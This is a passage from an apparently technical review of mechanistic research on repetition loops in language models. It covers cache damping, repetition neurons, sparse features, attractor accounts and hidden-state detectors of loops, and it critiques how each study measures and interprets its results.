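where Σ is the covariance of the value vectors and Σ_Δ is the covariance between each vector and the next, made symmetric. The eigenvalue λ is then the lag-one autocorrelation along u, meaning the correlation between vₜ·u and vₜ₊₁·u. It is close to 1 for a direction that changes slowly, 0 if successive values are unrelated and −1 if they alternate in sign.

In a run that collapsed around token 1,000, the largest eigenvalue rose towards 1 in some layers while the second largest dropped towards 0. Du and Tanaka-Ishii conclude that a single persistent direction had come to dominate. An eigenvalue near 1 is not enough to identify collapse, because the appendix shows a run without collapse in which the largest eigenvalue was also close to 1 in most layers. Ordinary text has a lasting topic and style, so some persistent directions are expected. But most of the other eigenvalues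 in that run stayed between about 0.5 and 0.8, so a widening gap between the two largest eigenvalues is a better sign of collapse. The paper plots only one run of each kind, so the evidence for this sign is thin.

The gap is also unexpected for a settled verbatim loop. If the value vectors repeat exactly with period P and point in sufficiently different directions, the eigenvalues are cos(2πk/P) for k from 1 to P − 1. The largest, cos(2π/P), occurs twice for any period above two, because motion around a cycle needs two coordinates, like the height and sideways position of the tip of a clock hand. A loop with a period of 30 should therefore have two eigenvalues of 0.98, then two of 0.91. One eigenvalue near 1 and another near 0 looks more like a slow drift in one direction than a cycle. Perhaps the values were still moving towards their limit, or perhaps the estimate of the second eigenvalue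 is unreliable when the text repeats.

### Damping the cache

Du and Tanaka-Ishii then tested whether weakening the persistent directions prevents collapse. Their method, Reinforced Mode Regulation, estimates up to eight eigenvalues per head and weakens the directions whose eigenvalue exceeds 0.8. It removes about 70% of the newest value vector's component along those directions, about 42% for a token 100 positions back, and about 6% for one 500 back. Adjusting once every ten tokens is enough. The method does not change the keys, because that would alter which tokens attention selects. Unlike *LoopGuard*, it also keeps every token in the cache.

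A run counted as free of collapse if its dimension stayed above 8 throughout the generated text.

| Setting | Tokens generated | Standard decoding | With damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 1,000 | 8% | 56% |
| Entropy 1.0 | 1,000 | 5% | 33% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 4,000 | 6% | 99% |

As a control, the researchers damped the same number of randomly chosen directions equally strongly, and fewer runs avoided collapse than when they damped the persistent directions. The choice of directions therefore matters, and disturbing the cache is not enough by itself. Typical sampling, which favours tokens about as surprising as the average under the model's predicted distribution, didn't prevent collapse at low randomness and sometimes did worse than standard decoding.

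The random-direction control is the strongest part of the study because it links slow directions in the cache to what happens later in the text. But the improvement is partial, since two thirds of the damped runs at an entropy of 1.0 still collapsed. This fits poorly with the abstract's claim of stable generation down to 0.8.

A more serious problem is that the paper judges the damping by the correlation dimension itself. The damping changes the values that feed into the next-token probabilities, and the dimension measures how varied those probabilities are, so the method could raise the dimension without making the text less repetitive. The paper also counts exact loops directly in the text, and these became more common over the same range of temperatures in which the dimension fell. But those counts come from standard decoding, so they support the dimension as an indicator of loops and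 don't test the damping.

Two language models also rated text quality from 0 to 10. The comparison included only runs that had avoided collapse, at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, to check whether damping harms healthy text. For 1,000-token texts, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model rated coherence 8.26 without damping and 8.27 with it. Its scores for introducing new information were 7.21 without damping and 7.14 with it. GPT-5-mini's scores for new information were much lower, at 2.51 without damping and 2.22 with it, on a scale where 3 means minimal advancement. If GPT-5-mini's scores are accurate, a dimension above 8 doesn't guarantee that a text is making progress, with or without damping.

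The main experiments use one prompt and one base model with 4 billion parameters, but the appendix covers 60 encyclopedia texts, with 96 completions of 4,000 tokens each at a temperature of 1.0. In most cases the dimension stayed clearly higher with damping. Damping also helped Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which were slightly more resistant to collapse to begin with. The effect is therefore probably not peculiar to one article or model, though all of these results concern continuations of encyclopedia articles and use the dimension as the outcome.

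The threshold of 0.8 creates another gap, because the largest eigenvalue of a pure cycle depends on its period.

| Period | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.98 |

The method can therefore detect a pure cycle only if its period is at least ten. Most of the loops Farid found in small models were longer than that, but the crash loop and other short repeats were not. A loop on a single token like "Portuguese" has no eigenvalue once its value vectors stop changing. Short loops may still trigger the damping while they are settling, because a slow drift towards the limit is persistent. Sorting the runs by period would show whether short loops escape detection.

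### The dimension of hidden states

Du and Tanaka-Ishii damp the value cache but measure the output probabilities, so they partly infer the collapse of the internal path. Their earlier paper gives one reason to think the outputs reflect the internal state. In many dynamical systems, the full state can be reconstructed by stacking several successive measurements. Stacking successive log-probability vectors barely changed the dimension, which suggests that a single vector already contains most of the relevant information. They tested this on texts in general rather than on loops.

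Jaca and colleagues computed the correlation dimension directly from the hidden states of a reasoning model, which have 1,536 entries each. In the first layer, the states looked much like random vectors, apart from the effects of repeated tokens. In the last layer, the sequence of states had a dimension far below 1,536. Random sampling disrupted this structure in the last layer but left the first layer largely unaffected. The exact dimension depended on how the researchers measured distance.

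The texts were ordinary chains of thought, so a low-dimensional path in the last layer is normal and doesn't indicate a loop. To show that hidden states collapse, a study would have to find that the dimension falls further when a loop starts, using the same layer and distance measure. These results don't include that comparison.

### Losing count of the copies

Another kind of collapse affects a model's ability to tell how often something has repeated. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a text of n tokens with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. The paper proves that the final hidden states of the two texts become arbitrarily close as n grows, if the influence of position fades with distance.

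The proof resembles the averaging argument in the previous section. The extra token's share of the attention shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, and the rest of the attention pattern hardly changes. Both texts also end in the same token, so the part of the hidden state that bypasses attention is identical. The two states therefore converge in every layer.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so at some point the difference disappears. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, to count the ones in strings of ones. After about 50 digits, one more digit changed the final hidden state by about the smallest difference the number format can represent. The states converged more slowly with random digits. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

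The effects show up in counting tasks. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to add up or count long runs of ones, it very often answered 100, apparently because 100 is a common number. A model that miscounts this way can't reliably stop after the requested number of copies.

The theorem covers only a single repeated token, which is a loop with a period of one. In that case, the successive states settle at a point, so the path collapses. In a longer loop, different tokens enter the model at different points of the cycle, and their states can stay distinct however long the loop lasts. The difference between one pass and the next, such as the fortieth and the forty-first, may still disappear. The condition on position also matters. Barbero and colleagues show that the attention patterns for the scores 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 never converge, however long the sequences are.

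*Repetition, Not Length* (2026) measured a related effect in text-to-speech models, which often fail to speak a repeated phrase the right number of times. It used the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions their path uses substantially. A path spread equally over ten directions has an effective rank of 10, and the rank falls towards 1 as one direction dominates. As the repeated texts got longer, the rank grew at 0.46 times the rate for non-repetitive texts of the same length, so text length can't explain the difference. However, the input text was already repetitive, and the rank still grew. Repetition therefore slowed the path's spread into new directions but did not shrink the space it had already covered.

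### Crowded token representations

An older hypothesis is that repetition comes from the geometry a model has before it generates anything. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, found that the final hidden states of different tokens in a sentence had cosine similarities above 0.95 in the smallest GPT-2. They argued that this crowding, called anisotropy, causes repetition because a model that barely distinguishes between positions tends to produce the same tokens at each of them.

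They proposed two remedies. One is an additional training loss that pushes the hidden states of different tokens apart. The other is a decoding method, contrastive search, which takes the k most likely candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) × probability − α × (highest cosine similarity to any earlier token's hidden state).

Suppose α is 0.6, and one candidate has a probability of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.95, while the other has a probability of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.4. Their scores are −0.29 and −0.16, so the method picks the less likely token. If crowding gives both candidates a similarity of 0.95, the scores are −0.29 and −0.49, and the method picks the more likely token, as greedy decoding would.

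Su and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared the share of repeated 4-grams in its continuations.

| Training | Greedy decoding | Contrastive search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.1% | 32.4% |
| With states pushed apart | 60.2% | 0.3% |

Human text scored 0.3%. Combining both remedies worked extremely well, but pushing the states apart left greedy decoding almost as repetitive as before, so crowding, the proposed cause, can't have been the main reason for the loops.

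A follow-up weakened the hypothesis further. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, measured anisotropy in 38 models across 16 languages, with between 117 million and 30 billion parameters. Only the small and medium English versions of GPT-2 were clearly anisotropic. GPT-2 Large was not, yet it still fell into loops under greedy decoding. Its diversity score, the product of the shares of non-repeated 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams, was 5.4% with greedy decoding and 93.6% with top-p sampling.

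Su and Collier kept the narrower claim that contrastive search needs well-separated hidden states to work. The method's success shows that a decoder can prevent loops by avoiding tokens whose hidden states are close to earlier ones, but not that this closeness causes the loops. A token that continues a verbatim loop will usually have a hidden state close to those of its earlier copies, whatever made the model favour it.

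## Neurons, features and heads that start or sustain loops

Similarity and dimension describe a model's state as a whole, so they don't show which components produce a loop. A component can be active during loops, necessary for them, or sufficient to cause them, and these claims are easy to confuse. A component that is active during a loop may only be responding to it, in which case removing the component wouldn't stop the loop. Even a necessary component may not be enough to cause a loop on its own.

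Recording a component's activity can show only whether that activity is associated with loops. Switching the component off tests whether it is necessary for a loop, although a loop that survives may mean that another component took over. Switching it on tests whether it is enough to cause a loop, but any large disturbance might push a model into repetition. Both interventions therefore need a control in which the same change is made to randomly chosen components.

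### Repetition neurons

Besides attention, each Transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. It computes thousands of numbers from the hidden state, multiplies each by its own fixed vector, and adds the results back to the hidden state. Each number is the activation of one neuron. Gemma-2B has 16,384 neurons in each of its 18 layers.

Hiraoka and Inui, in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when text starts to repeat. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. In each text, a run of ten tokens occurred three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They set the onset of repetition at the start of the second cycle, averaged each neuron's activation over the 30 tokens before the onset and the 30 tokens starting there, and ranked the neurons by the difference.

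With this choice of onset, the two windows contain the same words if the period is 30, so a difference in activation can't come from the words themselves. With shorter periods, the first window also contains ordinary text, so the difference could come partly from the words.

A few neurons differed clearly from the rest, and the top four in Gemma-2B became more active as the repetition continued. In all four models, the last layer had the most repetition neurons, with a second peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layer reproduce the earlier text. Both kinds depend on attention for information about the earlier copy.

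Hiraoka and Inui tested whether loops need these neurons by setting the neurons' activations to zero from the onset of repetition in 100 new repetitive texts per model. The number of texts that repeated fell by up to 25%, or 35% at the best settings, while switching off random neurons had less effect. Perplexity changed little. They conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem, but this kind of experiment doesn't measure how much of the repetition the neurons cause. If either of two groups of neurons could keep a loop going alone, switching off one group would change nothing, even though both contribute.

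They also added 1.0 to the neurons' activations, starting at the 51st token, in texts that had not repeated. This produced more loops than raising random neurons did, but random neurons also caused many loops, and perplexity became much worse. In one text about stainless steel sink drains, Gemma-2B finished its sentence, then repeatedly copied sentences from before the intervention. The neurons may therefore encourage copying in general rather than favour particular words. The evidence that these neurons are enough to cause loops is weaker than the evidence that some loops need them.

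### The same neurons in useful copying

Doan and colleagues applied the same ranking to Llama-3.1-8B and switched off 250 repetition neurons at a time. Switching off neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced repetition by up to 40%, and switching off neurons in the middle fifth also reduced it.

The side effects depended heavily on depth. In one set of tests, the model received ten labelled examples and had to classify a new input, either patterned like "XHXH" or unpatterned like "ZEWF". The table shows how much worse it became at recognizing patterned inputs and how far the BLEU score of its translations into English fell. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a 100-point scale.

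| Switched off | Loss in pattern recognition | Loss in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Middle repetition neurons | 2 to 7 percentage points | at most 0.8 |
| Late repetition neurons | 38 to 68 percentage points | 3.6 to 12.0 |
| Top 3% of induction heads | 53 to 77 percentage points | – |

The late neurons clearly support useful copying as well as loops. The middle ones are a better target, at least on these tests.

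Switching off the late neurons and the induction heads together reduced pattern recognition by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues interpret this as a chain in which induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons. But in a strict chain, switching off the neurons would have no further effect once the induction heads were off. Neither intervention removed every relevant component, so a chain remains possible, but two partly separate routes would explain the result at least as well.

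### Reversing one neuron

A loop might depend on far fewer than 250 neurons. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma 4, a family of instruction-tuned models that often loop on long factual lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for all the others.

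The experiment used eight list prompts with eight random seeds each, with and without a reasoning phase, for 128 runs per model. Each run was limited to 1,536 tokens at a temperature of 0.7. A run counted as a loop if it ended in a span of 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times, or if it contained four successive lines that differed only in their numbering. E2B looped in 13 runs, 12 of them on the constellations prompt.

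To find candidate neurons, they used gradients from one looping run to estimate how much each neuron raised the probability of the repeated word. They then tested edits in complete runs. The best single candidate was neuron 3513 in layer 10 of 35. Reversing its sign, so that the network subtracts the neuron's vector instead of adding it, eliminated all 13 loops.

This doesn't make the neuron necessary, because other neurons could sustain the same kind of failure. When Lazaridis and colleagues removed the three highest-ranked neurons in layer 10, four loops remained, on various constellation names. Reversing a neuron both removes a cause of the loop and pushes the model away from the repeated word.

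Neuron 3513 has almost no effect at any single step. In one running loop, E2B gave "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 0.99997. Removing the feed-forward output of layer 13 reduced this to 0.017, while removing neuron 3513 changed it by less than 0.0001. Yet removing neurons in a later layer that strongly supported the word only made the model settle on another constellation. The paper's explanation is that the small effect of neuron 3513 accumulates over hundreds of tokens. The components that write the repeated word are therefore not necessarily the ones to edit to prevent the loop.

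The stricter test used new seeds and six new prompts. Four were rewordings of the original prompts, and the other two were requests for the US states and the chemical elements. The table also includes larger edits to the other Gemma 4 models. The 26B model divides its feed-forward layers into "experts" and uses only some experts for each token.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 original runs | Loops in 96 new runs |
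|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed, 1 amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons removed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons removed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B | 3 of 3,840 experts removed | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

The one-neuron edit largely failed on the new runs. It fixed five loops and created three, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.73). The three-neuron edit to E4B did much better, beating all five random edits of the same size. The 26B edit did no better than random edits. All the loops in the new runs came from reworded prompts, so the results show only that the successful edits work on new wordings of familiar questions.

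In longer runs, the edit to the 31B model apparently turned many verbatim loops into semantic ones. Across 48 runs on three difficult lists, with limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, it reduced detected loops from 26 to 12. But runs that reached the limit without such a loop, usually because the model kept correcting itself, rose from 6 to 26, and fewer runs finished. In one run, the model kept returning to the title of a single television episode and announcing that it would now list the titles correctly. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the model lacks the facts it needs, which no edit of this kind can supply.

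The edits had small effects on general benchmarks. The one-neuron edit's largest loss was 2.6 percentage points, on following instructions, and the final edits for the four models lost less than one point on the benchmarks used to choose them. But the one-neuron edit reduced the number of new runs that ended naturally from 90 to 81. In the 31B model, the edit disrupted useful repetition. The original model often finished its constellation list by noting that there were none under W, none under X, and so on. At 4,000 tokens, the original model completed the list in five of eight runs and the edited model in one.

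A repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, can do more damage than the three-neuron edit. At a strength of 1.3, the penalty corrupted at least 20 of 30 Rust programs that E4B wrote, while the edit corrupted none. For example, with the penalty, E4B replaced the command `writeln!` with `writable!`, which does not exist.

### Sparse features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers study how combinations of neurons contribute to loops. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by examining the texts that activate it.

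Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, searched for features that cause repetition in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They strengthened one feature at a time while the model answered questions, and called it a repetition feature if the answer's repeat score, a weighted measure of how many words recur, reached 0.4. In layer 9 of GPT-2, strengthening all the repetition features raised the average score on questions that ask for lists from 0.37 to 0.72. Strengthening the same number of other features left it at 0.37.

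This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had selected features that caused repetition when strengthened. The labels also give reason for doubt, since many concern names, dates or mathematics, and one is just mentions of the name "Tom". A model pushed strongly towards a name at every step may well write it repeatedly, but this doesn't mean that the feature produces loops without intervention. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that strong steering of features can itself make a model repeat words or phrases.

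Weakening the features is a better test of their role in ordinary repetition. On the list questions, Yao and colleagues reduced the score from 0.37 to 0.19 in layer 9 of GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.19 in layer 24 of Llama. In layer 22 of Gemma, it fell only from 0.28 to 0.25. They didn't report the effect of weakening other features, so some of the reduction could come from disturbing the model.

They describe the method as harmless to performance, but perplexity was higher than with greedy decoding in five of nine combinations of model and question set. For GPT-2 on the list questions, it rose from 8.70 to 23.14. Repetitive text has unusually low perplexity, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean the answers got worse, but they checked answer quality directly on only a few questions.

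*Qwen-Scope* (2026) identified features from texts in which Qwen3-8B had begun to repeat endlessly on its own, which ties them more closely to real loops. Strengthening these features increased repetition in normal texts, and suppressing them reduced it in texts prone to loops. Harmless repetition used the same features, which the researchers had not expected. They decided against suppressing the features during training because that might damage normal repetition. The features are therefore good evidence of a mechanism for repeating text, but they don't mark a state that occurs only in runaway loops.

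### Loops from prose and loops from examples

Two runaway loops with the same text might depend on different components. Mahaut and Franzon, in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested this by producing the same repeated text in two ways. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. The model fell into repetition in 82% of cases.

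The researchers used these openings, extended where necessary up to the first cycle, as the natural prompts. For each one, they made an induced prompt by removing the opening and writing the repeated sequence twice. One such sequence compares ruthenium and iridium complexes as catalysts. Greedy decoding repeats the same sequence after either prompt, so any internal differences come from the earlier context.

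In the natural loops, the model gave the repeated tokens high probability from the early cycles. In the induced loops, their probability started much lower, rose sharply around the second cycle, and then converged with that in the natural loops. Part of the early difference is unsurprising, because no preceding text makes the first copy in an induced prompt likely, while the natural openings were included in the study because they led the model to that sequence.

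The attention heads also differed. Mahaut and Franzon trained a simple map from each head's output to vocabulary scores. They then measured how strongly each head favoured the loop's next token over the most likely alternative. A positive value means the head favoured the loop.

| Head | Natural loops | Induced loops |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 4 | peaks at cycle 2, then declines | stays high, reaching 0.15 |
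| Layer 9, head 9 | peaks at cycle 2, then declines slowly | declines faster, falling below 0 |
| Layer 8, head 12 | about 0.15 | negative |
| Layer 10, head 2 | never above 0.05 | about 0.15 |

In natural loops, most heads slightly promoted the repetition and none strongly counteracted it. In induced loops, most heads had almost no effect, and a few counteracted the repetition more strongly with each cycle. The delayed peak of the two shared heads suggests that a natural loop can start through one mechanism and then, once the context contains copies, also activate the mechanism that continues repeated examples.

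These measurements show which heads are active, but not which ones are necessary for a loop. The researchers didn't switch any heads off, and later layers can change or cancel what a head contributes. If layer 8, head 12 sustains natural loops, switching it off should weaken them and leave induced loops running.

The third comparison intervened on the decoder, not the heads. Mahaut and Franzon put different numbers of cycles in the prompt, then continued with top-p sampling. After several cycles, the induced loops usually kept their exact wording, even with p close to 1. The natural loops varied more in what they repeated. In one example, the greedy text was a download link for a *Mortal Kombat* series. After the induced prompt, the model reproduced this link at p = 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. After the natural prompt, it repeated a link for a different film at 0.2 and no longer repeated itself at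 1.0. The paper's discussion partly reverses this finding, but the measurements and the example agree with each other.

Two separate mechanisms would explain the difference, but the difference in prompts might also explain it. An induced prompt contains only copies, while a natural prompt also contains prose that gives the model other ways to continue. A fairer comparison would put unrelated prose of the same length before the induced copies.

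The contrast was also weaker in the smallest model, Pythia-70M, which relied on the same two heads in both conditions. Pythia-6.9B showed broadly the same pattern as the 1.4B model, but that test used lower numerical precision and fewer prompts.

### One attractor or several

In the sampling results, induced loops tended to resume the same text after being disturbed, while natural loops often moved to different text. This fits poorly with the idea that every loop leads to one attractor, since a disturbed loop should then return to the same set of states however it began. A model can therefore have a general tendency to repeat without always returning to the same sentence or cycle of states.

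The edits to Gemma 4 also suggest that the model has several separate loops. When asked to list the episodes of *Firefly*, the 31B model often got stuck repeating one title, and when asked for those of *The Wire*, it often repeated another. Removing only the neurons that ranked highly for both lists reduced the number of loops in 64 runs from 13 to between 9 and 11. Removing a separate set of neurons for each list eliminated the loops. Lazaridis and colleagues describe these loops as different attractor basins in the same layer, although they didn't test whether nearby states are drawn into them.

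The difference between the sets is limited evidence because the neuron rankings varied even between loops on the same prompt. On average, two such loops shared only about 10% of their top 100 neurons in E4B and 20% in the 31B model. Each loop may use different neurons, or the gradient method may produce noisy rankings.

Some components seem to be common to many loops. Hiraoka and Inui identified neurons linked to repetition by averaging over 1,000 texts, and switching these neurons off also reduced repetition in new texts. The results would be compatible if shared components detected repetition and encouraged copying, while other components determined which text the model copied. Loops with different wording might then have similar activity in the shared components but follow separate cycles. All loops could still share a region of hidden states, but this would have to be consistent with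 natural and induced loops responding differently to the same sampling.

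## Whether hidden states show a loop before the text does

A monitor that reads a model's hidden states during generation could classify the finished response, detect a loop in progress, or predict a loop before it starts. De Negri and colleagues treat these as separate tasks because only prediction leaves time to stop or redirect the model before it generates any looping text. The linear classifiers of Duan and colleagues separated looping from normal text almost perfectly, but the looping text had already begun to repeat, so that result doesn't show that the classifiers could predict loops.

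The usual metric for such monitors is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen looping response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. A response's score is often its highest token score, in which case AUROC doesn't depend on where that token appears. De Negri and colleagues demonstrated this with several probes, which are small classifiers that read hidden states. In one version they shuffled the token scores within each response, and in the other they set every score except the highest to the minimum. Both versions kept the highest score, so AUROC was identical. But the first alarm came before the loop's onset in about 95% of the loops flagged by the shuffled version, compared with only 1% or 2% of those flagged by the other.

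The model computes its hidden states from the text so far, so any information they contain about the future is already determined by that text and the model's weights. They may still make a coming loop easier to recognize. The important question is whether they indicate a loop while the text still reads normally or scores low on a simple measure of repetition.

### Ideas that recur before the wording does

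Duan and colleagues looked for early changes at the sentence level. For each response that ended in a statement loop, they averaged the last layer's hidden states over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters with similar averages. They then drew a graph with one node per cluster and an arrow for every step from one sentence to the next. The path began to circle among recurring nodes while the sentences still differed in wording. Once the text repeated verbatim, the path went round a fixed set of nodes, as it must when the sentences are identical.

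One cluster that Duan and colleagues print, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, contains "Wait, let me think differently" and a sentence about possibly having misread the problem. A cluster from Qwen3-8B groups text about the work getting too complicated with text about rereading the problem statement. Duan and colleagues conclude that the model is caught in a "semantic attractor" before it repeats any text exactly.

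The graphs are suggestive, but they cover only a few loops in two models, all from responses that did loop. Reasoning that doesn't loop also returns to earlier ideas, and any response with more than 200 sentences must use some cluster twice, though not necessarily in a regular order. The clustering used the complete response, including the loop, so a monitor couldn't have drawn the same graph while the model was still writing.

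Duan and colleagues also studied words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often start a sentence where the model drops one approach and tries another. Entropy is high at these words because the model could continue in several ways. Across 50 looping and 50 non-looping responses, the number of these words and their share of attention were both higher in a fixed window just before verbatim repetition than earlier in the response, during the loop, or in responses that didn't loop.

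Duan and colleagues say this concentration of attention drives the model into the loop. The numbers don't show this, because more of these words would attract a larger share of attention anyway, just as more copies do in a running loop. The words also appear in the output, so a program that counted "Wait" could detect much of the same change without access to hidden states.

Numerical loops can start without any failed attempts, so Duan and colleagues designed their alarm for statement loops only.

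### The cumulative-sum alarm

The alarm uses a standard method for finding a lasting change in a noisy series. For each sentence i, the linear classifier turns the average hidden state into a score xᵢ, which is higher the more the sentence resembles looping text. The monitor then updates a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + (xᵢ − r)).

The reference value r is the average score in responses that don't loop. S rises over a run of sentences that score above r, but a single odd sentence barely affects it. The alarm goes off when S stays above a threshold h for p sentences in a row.

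Suppose h is 3, p is 3, and the values of xᵢ − r for seven sentences are 0.5, −1, 1, 1.5, 1, 1 and 1. S then takes the values 0.5, 0, 1, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. S passes the threshold at the fifth sentence, and the alarm goes off at the seventh.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on eight reasoning models under greedy decoding, with at least 50 looping and 50 non-looping LoopBench responses per model. Depending on the model, the alarm went off before verbatim repetition in 64% to 76% of the looping responses, and it also went off in 24% to 34% of the non-looping ones. Alarms that came in time preceded the repetition by an average of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, or 37 to 51 sentences. With p set to 1, so that a single sentence above the threshold triggered the alarm, the method caught 72% to 86% of the loops in time but raised false alarms in 40% to 62% of the non-looping responses.

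The false alarms are surprisingly frequent. Duan and colleagues set h at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest value of S in 50 held-out normal responses per model. Even if h equaled that maximum, only about 2% of comparable new responses should exceed it. The test responses were presumably different in some way, and length is an obvious candidate. Because r equals the normal average, xᵢ − r averages zero in healthy text, so S behaves like a random walk that can't go below zero. Such a walk is typically twice as high after 400 sentences as after 100. Longer responses would therefore raise more false alarms, and a loop that starts late gives S more time to cross the threshold first. Setting r somewhat above the normal average would reduce this problem.

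### Predicting a loop or noticing one late

A semantic loop is already a repetition loop, so an alarm can come before the first exact repeat but after the loop began. Suppose the verbatim loop starts at token 6,000 and the alarm goes off at token 4,300. If the model stopped making progress at token 5,000, the alarm came 700 tokens before the loop began. If it stopped at token 4,000, the alarm came 300 tokens after.

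Duan and colleagues measured how far ahead of verbatim repetition their alarm fired, but they didn't date the start of the semantic loop. Their evidence suggests that in many cases the alarm more likely detected a semantic loop already under way than predicted one. The cluster graphs show ideas recurring before the exact repeats, and the alarm's classifier was trained to recognize sentences from loops. If it gives a high score to a sentence forty sentences before the verbatim loop, the simplest explanation is that the sentence is another failed retry much like those in the loop.

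Reviewers could settle this by marking where each response stopped making progress. It would also help to compare the hidden states with text-only measures, such as a count of "Wait" or the similarity between sentences. If those measures detected loops just as early, the hidden states would add nothing.

Such an alarm can still be useful, since stopping a semantic loop saves the tokens that the verbatim loop would have used. Duan and colleagues inserted their instruction to conclude when the alarm went off, instead of waiting for three repeats. The share of runs that finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens rose from 80% to 88% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version of DeepSeek-R1, and from 70% to 74% in the Llama version. Each model was tested on only 50 loops, so these gains amount to four runs and two runs, and could easily be chance.

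Even a true precursor would not by itself support the attractor account. A model that has run out of useful approaches is likely to repeat itself soon, whether or not its hidden states have entered a basin of attraction. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to disturb the model after the precursor appears but before the loop starts, and see whether the loop still forms.

### Other detectors

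Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, built a system that reads the last layer's hidden state at each paragraph break. To create training labels, they used a separate text-similarity model to find paragraphs that nearly matched earlier ones, then labeled everything from the first of several such paragraphs in a row as looping. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version of DeepSeek-R1, a linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99 on four benchmarks under greedy decoding. The system cuts the text after two flagged paragraphs and asks the model to finish. Across three models and three benchmarks, this shortened greedy responses by 25% to 57% on average, while accuracy changed by between −2.5 and +1.2 percentage points.

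This is a practical way to save tokens, but it detects only loops that have already started, because the labels turn positive once paragraphs repeat. Xie and colleagues describe the models as self-aware when trapped in a loop, but their evidence shows only that a classifier can detect from the hidden states that the text is repeating.

The classifier did worst on contest mathematics at a temperature of 0.6, where its AUROC was 0.80. In those responses, only 14% of the paragraphs after the labelled start of a loop were repeats, compared with 82% under greedy decoding. The model had evidently left many of the loops by itself, but the labels still counted the rest of each response as looping, which may explain part of the lower score. These escapes also conflict with the paper's general claim that models rarely leave loops on their own.

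In *Breaking the Loop*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search to find 2,388 inputs that trigger loops in eight models, including Llama-3 and GPT-4o. They found similar activation patterns during loops in different models, and their detector looks for this similarity in the feed-forward activations of all layers. Since repeated text produces similar activations, this too is evidence about loops already under way.

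Attention patterns are the basis of a classifier by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*. It sorts a partial response into direct answering, effective reflection, excessive reflection or persistent looping. The last two correspond roughly to semantic and verbatim loops, a distinction that most detectors lack. Across five models, the classifier was right 89.8% of the time. It uses only three numbers:

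- the trend in the share of attention that goes to the prompt;
- the highest similarity so far between the model's attention to words in the prompt and its attention to the same words in its own text;
- the logarithm of the number of tokens generated.

The last of these is length, and the first also depends on length, since the prompt's share of attention tends to shrink as the text grows. Looping responses continue until they reach the length limit, so a classifier can do well partly by detecting long responses.

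Zhang and colleagues also report that abnormal attention appears before repetition begins. According to De Negri and colleagues' summary of the result, the average looping score across responses passes moderate thresholds before the recorded onset. A few responses with very high early scores can raise the average that far, so it doesn't show how many loops would trigger an alarm in time. The loops also came from adversarial prompts or problems with missing information, so they may not resemble loops in ordinary use. When Zhang and colleagues shifted attention back towards its normal pattern after an alarm, the loop rate fell by an average of 9.8 percentage points.

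Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, tried to predict failure much earlier. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version of DeepSeek-R1 200 problems from a high-school mathematics contest, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. In the run used for prediction, 38% of the responses never finished their reasoning. They applied probes to the hidden state at token 150 in each of the 28 layers. The best probe, at layer 20, reached an AUROC of 0.61.

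In a second test, Oladri and colleagues applied a probe to layer 16 at nine positions between tokens 50 and 300. Its AUROC was 0.56 to 0.62, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for a classifier that used only entropy, repeated word sequences and token count. The probe's average advantage was 0.035 (p = 0.063). This slightly overstates the evidence, because they replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value. With 200 responses, that would give a probe with no information an average AUROC of about 0.53.

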